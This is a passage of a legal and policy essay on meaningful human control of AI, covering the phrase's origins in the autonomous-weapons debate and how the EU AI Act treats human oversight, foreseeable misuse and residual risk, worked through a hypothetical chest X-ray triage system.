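# Meaningful human control of AI: what law and scholarship require, and how they treat foreseeable misuse and residual risk

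## The standard and the question it leaves open

Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must have a real, not nominal, part in a decision made with artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners first applied it to weapons that pick their own targets. Doctors, data protection authorities and lawmakers now apply it, or a similar standard, to software that helps make decisions about patients, borrowers and citizens. The standard is appealing because software makes mistakes, and a person who can catch a mistake before it does harm, and answer for it afterwards, seems a natural safeguard. Nobody has settled how much that person must know or be able to do for their control to count as meaningful.

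### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry, however, described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said that letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor readings would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system applied the laws of war properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper published that April, compared the two positions and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. It shares its name with a provision of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions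 and is unrelated to the numbered articles of the EU's AI Act.

A bare promise of "human control" rules out very little because, as Article 36 pointed out, no one imagines a fully autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some parameters of its mission. The paper therefore listed three minimum requirements for control to be meaningful. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the effects the weapon will have there, the reason the system has proposed a particular object, and the aims of the mission. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but on this view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that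 each require a new assessment of target and context.

The phrase spread quickly, often without the words "over individual attacks". Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that humans should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By May 2014 many states had welcomed the idea as a basis for the weapons negotiations in Geneva. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with coining the term and noted that, in the shortened version, speakers could mean control over a weapon system as a whole, over its critical functions, or over each attack. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others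 thought a reliable and predictable design could be enough, without anyone deciding each case. UNIDIR did not consider the vagueness disqualifying, since the laws of war already contain terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

Engineers and ethicists then applied the idea outside warfare. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on properties that AI developers can build towards, cites work on automated driving and smart homes. In medicine, Braun, Hummel and colleagues, in *Towards meaningful human control*, applied the concept, which they called attractive but somewhat fuzzy, to software that advises clinicians. The British data protection regulator says that human input into a decision "needs to be meaningful". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, contrast this requirement with work in public administration, where Green's 2022 article on government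 algorithms argued that policies requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He wrote that such policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and escape accountability for the harm.

Meaningful human control still has no agreed definition after more than a decade of use. In their survey chapter *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) found broad support for the ideal but wide disagreement about how to put it into practice. The chapter also gives two origins for the concept. Its introduction credits the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose account appeared in 2018, while a later passage correctly credits Article 36 and dates the concept to 2013.

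### In, on and out of the loop

Before anyone spoke of meaningful control, people usually described a person's role by its position relative to a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, gave the definitions that the weapons debate still uses. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. More important than these definitions is the report's qualification that some weapons with a person on the loop are supervised in such a limited way that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. Human Rights Watch counted these as fully autonomous, and kept that reading when it compared its categories with the US Defense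 Department's terms (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by causal role rather than spatial position. When a human is in the loop, the process produces no output without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent or change it. The difference is clearest in two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. In the first, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so a person who does nothing stops it. In the next, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, so a person who does nothing lets it run.

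None of this establishes whether the person has control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes an operator who presses a weapon's fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. He is in the loop by anyone's definition, since nothing fires without him, and he supplies the positive action that Article 36 had asked for in April. But he cannot know whether the sensors have picked up an armoured vehicle or a school bus with a warm engine, and a wire from the light to the trigger would hit the same targets. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

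Baum and Laux accept this. They define a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, but they say that this describes only the person's position and leaves open whether the person has the capacities, information and authority to make it count. A supervisor on the loop who has a clear view and enough time to step in may well have more control than the person who signs off. Counting interventions is not enough to measure control, because someone who watches closely and rightly leaves a good output alone does not intervene, although she would have stopped a bad one.

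Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop terms altogether. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the motors, whereas being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means only being told what is happening. The phrase "human in the loop" can therefore lead readers to assume that a person controls a system when that person may only be kept informed. They call exploiting this confusion "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. This is a good test, but the loop terms remain useful for the narrower purpose of recording what happens if the human does nothing.

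### A system that sorts chest X-rays

The discussion below uses the example of a hypothetical hospital system that reads each chest X-ray as it arrives and marks those it rates as urgent, such as those that seem to show a collapsed lung. Marked images go to the top of a radiologist's worklist. The radiologist eventually opens every image, marked or not, and writes the report that the ward acts on. Under the EU AI Act, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the "provider", and the hospital that uses it is the "deployer".

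Whether this radiologist is in or on the loop depends on the decision. Baum and Laux make the same observation about a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route. The radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis, because there is no report until she writes one, but at most a switch for the order of the worklist. The system sorts by default, and she can open an unmarked image first but has little reason to, since she has not seen it yet. If the system fails to mark a collapsed lung on a busy afternoon, the patient waits for hours without anyone having decided that he should.

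She may also not be the person the hospital relies on to watch the system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that a system's user and its overseer can be different people. The hospital might ask its head of radiology to compare the system's marks with the finished reports every week. That check comes too late for the patient who waited, but it could lead the hospital to have the system adjusted or to withdraw it. In other products, the user is also the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes chatbots whose providers tell users to check the answers, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that ask the user to approve steps as they go.

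### Risk, misuse and what remains

Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines several of the terms needed here, including risk, intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers amended the article in 2026 but left those three definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A false alarm from the X-ray system may be common but mild, since it moves other patients back in the queue. A missed collapsed lung may be rare but severe. Both errors add to the risk, and a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

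*Intended purpose* is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. According to the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, this purpose is set by the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. If the X-ray company states in its instructions that the system only sorts images and that a radiologist must read every one, but promises in a brochure that hospitals can "skip the normals", its account of the product's purpose becomes less clear.

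*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that one could reasonably expect. It does not require bad intent. For example, staff on a night shift with only one doctor might begin to treat "unmarked" as "normal" and send patients home before anyone has read the image. The hospital's booking software might also automatically cancel a follow-up appointment because the image has no mark.

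Article 3 does not define *residual risk*. The term ordinarily means the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Suppose the company has tested the X-ray system on images from similar hospitals and corrected the faults it found, and the hospital has trained its staff, but the system still leaves three of every hundred urgent images unmarked. (Both the hospital and the figure are hypothetical.) The residual risk consists of those three unmarked images and the harm that delay may do to the patients.

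The Act's list of definitions also omits *automation bias*, but Article 14 explains it as the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. In the hospital, the radiologist would show this bias if she gave an unmarked image a quicker look because the software had already passed it. Discussing the very similar case of breast cancer screening, Baum and Laux explain that a person's value as a check often depends on forming a judgment independently of the machine. The three images the software missed are unmarked, so the bias would weaken her attention where the system has failed.

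These categories overlap in borderline cases. The radiologist's hurried reading of unmarked images is arguably foreseeable misuse if the instructions require equal care with every image, but without that instruction it looks like ordinary use of a product with a known weakness.

### "Effective" oversight and "meaningful" control

The AI Act words its requirement for human oversight differently from Article 36's standard. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The article does not use the expression "meaningful human control". These duties do not apply yet. Under the timetable that the European Parliament adopted, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

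The two standards also differ in what they require. Article 36 wanted a human to initiate each attack and be accountable for it. Article 14 contains neither demand in general form. It emphasizes the overseer's ability to understand the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, whereas the April 2013 list doesn't mention a stop button. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes the Article 14 duty as a requirement that a human be able to override, not that a human be present. The hospital's worklist shows how a system can go some way towards meeting one standard without meeting the other. A head of radiology who understands the sorting and can switch it off provides some of the oversight Article 14 requires, but no person takes a positive action before an image drops to the bottom of the queue. Whether "effective" and "meaningful" amount to the same thing therefore has to be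 checked source by source.

Two questions make the comparison possible. The first is how much control is enough: what the radiologist has to know, how much time she needs, and whether she can disagree with the software without justifying herself each time. The second is what happens to the risk that the other safeguards do not remove. Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems are applied, and Braun and colleagues want clinicians and patients to deliberate on whatever risk and uncertainty remain. Both leave people to deal with what testing and design did not remove. This lowers the risk if the radiologist can find the three missed images in time; otherwise the patients face the same risk as before, and the hospital has a named person to hold responsible.

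## What the EU AI Act asks of the people who oversee a system

Article 14, "Human oversight", places most of its duties on the provider, who must supply a system that people can oversee. Under Article 26, the deployer must then find those people and equip them. Both articles cover only "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The hypothetical X-ray system probably qualifies in the first way, as a medical device.

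### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires that "effective" oversight be possible while a system is in use, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. This duty covers the interface, which for the X-ray company is the screen that shows the radiologist which images the software has marked, and perhaps how confident it was. Because the duty concerns the period of use, a thorough review by the company's own engineers before the sale doesn't satisfy it.

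Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The X-ray company might program the worklist to raise an alert when an unmarked image has waited more than an hour, or tell hospitals to have a second doctor read a sample of unmarked images every day. Either way, the company chooses the measure before it sells the system. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on human oversight and fairness in the Act, objects that this leaves the deployer merely carrying out someone else's measures.

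Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
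- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Corrêa and colleagues sort these abilities into understanding and acting. The Act doesn't specify whether one person must have all of them. In the hospital, the radiologist can disregard a mark, but perhaps only the head of radiology can have the sorting switched off. The proportionality clause seems to allow this division, as long as the radiologist can reach someone who can stop the system when she notices a problem.

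The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest on the list. A radiologist trained on automation bias is aware of it but may still look more quickly at unmarked images. The third can even work against the others. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took an explanation as general evidence that a system was competent and did not engage with its content, because doing so takes effort. Explanations can also raise trust in a malfunctioning system. If the X-ray software colours the part of the lung that led to its rating, the radiologist may find the rating more convincing whether or not it is right. The Act treats transparency as an aid to oversight and, as the article points out, makes no provision for this side effect. It also doesn't address how hard it is for people to take over suddenly from a system that normally runs by itself, which is when someone would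 press the stop button.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Here the Act does require a positive human step before each action, as Article 36 asked for with weapons. It is unclear whether "separately" means the two people must work independently. A second officer who knows a colleague has already confirmed the match is a weaker check.

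The two-person rule also doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities have obvious uses for such systems in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect. The European Commission's *Article 26* still provides some protection when a system identifies people from recorded material. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They need something besides the match, but the provision doesn't require a second person.

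### Whom the deployer must assign

Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define any of these terms. A radiologist who oversees diagnostic software is competent to read chest X-rays, but she may not know on which images the software performs badly, so her training would have to cover that. Authority presumably means that she can contradict the software in her report without first asking permission. Support is the vaguest of the four terms. It could mean a telephone number for technical problems, a colleague's second opinion, or enough staff for her to read each image properly.

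Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to decide how they use their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A hospital that preferred the narrow meaning could cite this freedom to argue that the number of images on a radiologist's list is its own business. But a schedule that makes those measures impossible to carry out is hard to defend as a way of implementing them. Corrêa and colleagues go further and argue that the freedom comes with an obligation to identify and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them. Article 26 doesn't state such an obligation, but the proposal is sensible, since only the hospital knows how its radiologists will work with the software.

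Reading time can also become a legal duty more directly. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the X-ray company's instructions said that a radiologist needs at least a minute for every unmarked image, a hospital that allowed her less would be breaking the Act. The company has little commercial reason to write this, because hospitals buy such software partly to save time.

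The division of labour also creates a problem. The company chooses the oversight measures without knowing that one of its customers, a hospital, has only one doctor on duty at night, and the hospital has no say in the design. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act doesn't oblige providers and deployers to cooperate on oversight before the system is first used. Providers must monitor their products once they are on the market, and can then learn from deployers whether the measures work, but by that time patients have been exposed to the ones that don't. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that providers and deployers talk before first use, and that providers design interfaces flexible enough for each deployer to decide when its overseers step in.

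### A result or a capacity

Whether all this amounts to "effective" oversight depends on what the word means, and Article 14 doesn't define it. It could mean that having a person there makes harm less likely or less severe, or that the person is able to notice a problem and act on it, whether or not she ever needs to.

The wording of Article 14 favours capacity, since paragraph 1 refers to systems that people "can" oversee and paragraph 4 to people who "are enabled" to do certain things. A capacity requirement also fits the provider's position, because a provider can build an interface and write instructions but cannot control what happens in a hospital it doesn't run. The article's purpose, however, points towards results, since under paragraph 2 oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act does not name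 human autonomy as an aim of oversight, although earlier EU ethics guidelines and much of the academic literature do. If keeping people in charge were valuable in itself, a capacity that never made anyone safer might still be worth requiring, but the stated aim of Article 14 gives less support to that view.

The choice affects what a provider has to prove. A provider can demonstrate a capacity largely through documents, such as a list showing that the interface has an override and that the manual describes the software's known weaknesses, but it has to measure a result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a corresponding range of possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works.

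### Ten seconds per image

Suppose the hospital's schedule leaves the radiologist ten seconds for each image. She has had the training and can contradict the software whenever she likes, without having to justify it.

Paragraph 4 requires more than the power to intervene. She has that power, since the override exists and she knows how to use it, and both facts would appear on a checklist. But she must also be enabled to *decide* to use it "in any particular situation", and she needs some basis for that decision. A large collapsed lung may be obvious within ten seconds. When a small one near the top of the chest would take her forty seconds to find, she can override the software but has no opportunity to discover that she should. If capacity includes having that basis, her oversight is effective for some images but not others, and neither she nor the hospital can tell in advance which.

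On the result reading, the answer depends on how many errors she finds. If the hospital takes 1,000 urgent images in a year and the software leaves three in every hundred unmarked, as assumed earlier, 30 will be unmarked. Suppose the radiologist recognises 18 of them at ten seconds per image and would recognise 27 if she had a minute for each. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) Ten-second oversight reduces the risk considerably compared with having nobody read the unmarked images, but it misses 12 urgent cases, four times as many as the three missed with one-minute oversight. A result reading therefore needs a benchmark, and Article 14 doesn't supply one. The word "minimise" in paragraph 2 suggests that a small improvement over nothing is not enough, but it doesn't specify how large the improvement must be.

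Results are also awkward as a legal test because a careful radiologist and a careless one produce the same outcome in a month when the software makes no mistakes. A provider that has not yet sold its system has no outcomes to show except from trials. For these reasons, the fuller capacity reading seems the most defensible of the three. Under that reading, results serve as evidence of capacity. If a radiologist finds almost none of the software's errors, that is a strong reason to doubt that she was able to find them.

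### What the commentators add

The legal scholar Melanie Fink wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act (Hart Publishing, May 2026). According to *Human in the loop*, a summary from her university, Leiden, the chapter groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, her comprehension of the system, and the environment in which she works. The radiologist has authority and, if she was trained well, comprehension. The ten-second limit looks like a defect in her environment, which Fink's scheme has the advantage of treating separately. Paragraph 4 has no separate entry for working conditions, so someone who went through it item by item could easily overlook them.

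In a podcast about public authorities that use AI, which Leiden University describes on the same page, Fink also distinguishes between human roles focused on the output, the process and accountability. She thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output but are better placed to hear the person whom a decision affects. In her view, oversight works best when someone defines its goal beforehand and matches it to a task that people can do well.

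Having only ten seconds per image weakens the radiologist's check on the output more than her other roles. She remains just as accountable, because her name is on the report however little time she had for it. Fink describes civil servants in a comparable position, formally accountable for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, as set up for failure. Fink's scheme is less helpful for the check on output. Somebody in radiology has to find what the software missed, so the hospital can't simply give the radiologist a more suitable role. It could give her better conditions, or arrange the work so that finding errors doesn't depend on her alone. The second option fits Fink's warning that the presence of a human must not become an excuse for reducing other safeguards.

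Corrêa and colleagues ask who oversees a system under the article, what they oversee, how, and when. They assess whether these rules serve fairness, which they understand as freedom from discrimination, accountability, and empathy, meaning attention to a person's particular circumstances. They conclude that the Act does so only in part. One reason, which applies directly to the radiologist, is that the Act has no safeguard on how long human intervention should last. They accept that lawmakers could not set a number of minutes for every system from exam grading to border control. But the Act could have required "sufficient time", judged by the features of the system, and they suggest the state of the art in the relevant field as a standard. A hospital could apply this without much difficulty by asking how long radiologists normally need for a chest X-ray without the software, and ten seconds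 would be enough only if that were close to normal practice.

Of the article's three fairness concerns, discrimination and accountability matter more here than empathy. If the software misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men, a radiologist with time to compare cases may notice the pattern, but one with ten seconds per image almost certainly won't. On accountability, the article warns that without organisational measures the burden falls on the appointed overseer, the "last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Empathy matters less in reading an image than in deciding a student's marks, though a radiologist with more time could at least read the referral note. The article derives all three concerns from a literature review and the text of the Act, and doesn't test whether spending longer on each case produces fairer decisions.

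Its most practical suggestion is that a deployer could reduce over-reliance by requiring overseers to make an independent check before they look at the AI's output. This is possible only if the provider's interface doesn't display the output first. The X-ray system has this problem, because even if the marks were hidden, a radiologist could tell how the software had rated an image from its place in the worklist. The hospital could have radiologists read some images in random order, but only if the company's software allows it.

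Corrêa and colleagues cite Enqvist's 2023 article on oversight in the AI Act for the view that transparency and oversight depend on each other. An overseer can only monitor a system that keeps records of its operation and produces output she can interpret, and her monitoring can in turn make the system's workings clearer to others. They also cite the article on timing, because the law leaves unclear how long an intervention should last and what should trigger or intensify one. Enqvist was writing about the bill, before lawmakers adopted the final text in 2024, but Corrêa and colleagues find the same gap in the Act itself.

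A trigger for closer review helps the radiologist more than a general appeal for time. Without one, she has ten seconds for every image, however difficult. The hospital may not be able to give her a minute for each, but it could have her take longer over an unmarked image when the software's rating was close to the threshold or the referring doctor suspected a collapsed lung. Ten seconds might then be acceptable for the remaining images, provided that the hospital had checked how many errors occur among them.

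On most of these readings, the radiologist falls short of effective oversight for at least some images, but the X-ray company may still have complied with the law. If its interface and instructions would allow a radiologist with a reasonable workload to oversee the system, the hospital is at fault under Article 26(2) for not giving her the necessary support. If the company designed the product assuming someone would glance at each image for ten seconds, it also has a problem under Article 14. No court has decided such a case, because neither duty applies yet.

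### Adding a human does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider cannot avoid these duties for the uses listed in Annex III by placing a person between its system and the final decision. Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of those uses. The Commission writes that a human's involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change that purpose. For example, software that a bank uses to rate the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk even if a loan officer approves every decision. Article 14 requires oversight because a system is high-risk, so if oversight took the system out of that class, it would also remove the duty to provide oversight.

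Human involvement can still matter indirectly, through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that fall under an Annex III use but pose no significant risk of harm, if they meet at least one of four conditions and don't profile people. According to the draft, the type and degree of human involvement may help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves work a human has already completed. Human involvement has no further role in the exemption, and the provider cannot obtain it "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

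The draft also covers providers that split a system into parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would qualify for the exemption alone. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a high-risk purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales materials promote those uses.

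The guidelines remain a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published that version by late November 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also will not explain what "effective" means. The Commission states in the general part of the draft that these guidelines deal only with classification, and that others will follow on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers.

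### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It is dated 8 July 2026 and, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. A bank's credit-scoring software, which Annex III covers, will come under the oversight rules on 2 December 2027. Medical devices such as the hospital's X-ray system, along with the other Annex I products, will follow on 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus also lightens some requirements for certain safety components in Annex I products. A medical device company would therefore have to check which duties still apply to it in full.

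Under the transitional rule that Legal 500 describes, a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company sells the X-ray system to the hospital in early 2028 and never changes it significantly, Article 14 might not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have a special deadline, which the Commission's draft guidelines put at 2 August 2030. This deadline could apply to some public hospitals.

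Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement, so a standard on oversight would probably give the first detailed explanation of what "effective" means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the oversight standard is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to decide for themselves what effective oversight requires and defend that decision to the authorities.

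## How the EU AI Act treats foreseeable misuse and the risk that remains

Article 14 works together with Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to work out how its product could do harm, reduce that harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has to document this process, called a risk management system, and repeat it throughout the product's life. Overseers are one way of reducing harm, but the Act doesn't make clear whether the provider may already rely on them when it judges the remaining risk.

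### The steps in Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, the provider also evaluates any other risks it finds in its monitoring data. It must then adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures.

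Under paragraph 5, these measures must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where the provider cannot eliminate a risk, it must add mitigation and control measures as appropriate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. When choosing measures, it must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect of the deployer and the system's probable setting. The remaining risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this or what threshold applies, so the provider decides in the first instance.

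The German engineering association VDE says that Article 9 sets no order of priority among these measures and that the order comes from standards such as EN 18228, which put safe design first, protective measures next, and information and training last. Article 9 does imply part of this order, since control measures are for risks that the provider "cannot" eliminate. VDE also states that a provider may not market a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which Article 9 only implies.

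Before the sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. The X-ray company might decide that its software must mark at least 97 of every 100 urgent images. Passing that test would show that the software performs as planned, but not whether patients should have to accept up to three missed images in every 100 urgent ones.

Article 9 is better read as requiring providers to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them, although its drafting is untidy. Paragraph 2 includes misuse in the step on estimation and evaluation, but its duty to adopt measures refers only to the risks identified for intended use. Read literally, that would let a provider evaluate a misuse and then do nothing about it. Paragraph 5 supports the broader reading because it requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated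 under paragraph 2 as a whole, which includes misuse. There would also be little point in making a provider evaluate a risk that it could then ignore. The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in an appendix to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), was clearer. It required the remaining risk to be acceptable in intended use or under foreseeable misuse, and obliged the provider to tell users about that risk, but Article 9 contains neither clause.

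Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had proposed this limit. It protects the X-ray company from having to solve a hospital's staffing problems. Taken literally, however, it would also exclude any risk that nothing can reasonably reduce from the judgment of acceptability. It makes more sense to read paragraph 3 as determining which hazards the provider must work on, and to count all the risk that remains from those hazards when judging acceptability.

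### Two misuses of the X-ray system

Suppose radiologists at the hypothetical hospital stop reading unmarked images. The company's instructions require them to read every image, but after months in which almost every unmarked image has turned out to be normal, some will see no reason to continue. Under Recital 65 of the Act, providers should cover uses that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour" given the particular system's characteristics. A worklist that puts apparently normal images at the bottom makes this shortcut very predictable.

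The company can estimate the harm. In the earlier example, the software left 30 urgent images unmarked in a year, and a radiologist with a minute for each recognised 27 of them. If she doesn't read them, she recognises none. The company could redesign the worklist so that a case stays open until someone has viewed the image, or mix unmarked images with marked ones so that no pile of "normals" forms. As a control measure, it could send the head of radiology a daily count of unread images. It should also tell the hospital that the software misses three urgent images in every hundred. Some risk would remain, because the software can record that a radiologist opened an image but not whether she looked at it properly.

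Suppose the hospital uses the system on children, although the company tested it only on adults and its instructions exclude anyone under 18. This could happen without anyone deciding it, if the hospital's X-ray machines send every chest image to the software, including those from the children's ward. The company has no data on children, so it cannot estimate the error rate for them, which may differ from the three in a hundred it found for adults.

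The remedy is easier than for unread images. The software could look up the patient's date of birth and refuse to rate images of children. This is clearly feasible, so a warning in the manual alone would probably not satisfy paragraph 5. The software would still rate images of children whose date of birth is missing or wrong. A radiologist who sees that the patient is six can disregard the rating if somebody has told her that the company never tested the software on children.

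Article 9 also requires providers to consider, "in view of its intended purpose", whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18. This clause protects these patients less than the general duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse, because the system's intended purpose excludes them. If the company's brochure promised faster diagnosis "for patients of all ages", treating children would arguably be part of the intended purpose, and the company should have tested the software on them.

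Under Recital 65, a provider should not have to train its system further to address misuse, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. The company can therefore block children's images without training its software to read them.

### Misuse on purpose

The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse neither requires nor excludes bad intent, and deliberate misuse can be foreseeable. A hospital manager might order staff to discharge everyone with an unmarked image to save money. A doctor who wants his patient seen sooner might resubmit an image with the contrast altered until the software marks it. The company can predict both about as easily as it can predict a tired radiologist's mistakes.

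The engineering guide *Risk Management System*, from aai-institute, treats use outside the intended purpose "by a malicious actor" as a separate case that Article 9 requires providers to assess, in addition to foreseeable misuse. Article 9 has no such category, so the guide is right only where the abuse is foreseeable or where monitoring after the sale reveals it.

A different part of the Act better supports counting deliberate abuse as reasonably foreseeable misuse. In 2026 the European Union banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system isn't intended to produce such material but foreseeably can, its provider needs safeguards that take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The recital extends this to foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification", and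 people who do that nearly always do it on purpose. The ban is in Article 5 and doesn't govern the X-ray system, but the rules that do govern it use the same defined term, and it would be odd if the term covered deliberate conduct in one place and not the other.

By analogy, Article 9 probably covers the doctor who plays with the contrast. The cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 cover a criminal who breaks into the hospital's network and rewrites the software.

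### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, it also happens if the deployer makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose.

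A hospital that runs children's images through the unchanged product probably does none of these things, because it hasn't altered the software and the system was already high-risk. It remains a deployer, but it breaches its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions. If its IT department retrained the software on children's images, the hospital would probably have made a substantial modification and would have to go through the steps of Article 9 itself. This is slightly perverse, because a hospital that tries to adapt the software to children takes on more duties than one that uses it on them untested.

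After such a modification, the X-ray company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but it would have to help the hospital. The version of Article 25 adopted in 2026 requires the company to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The X-ray company could hardly use that exception, because its product was high-risk from the start.

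The line between adjusting a product and substantially modifying it is still unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### Can the provider count the overseer?

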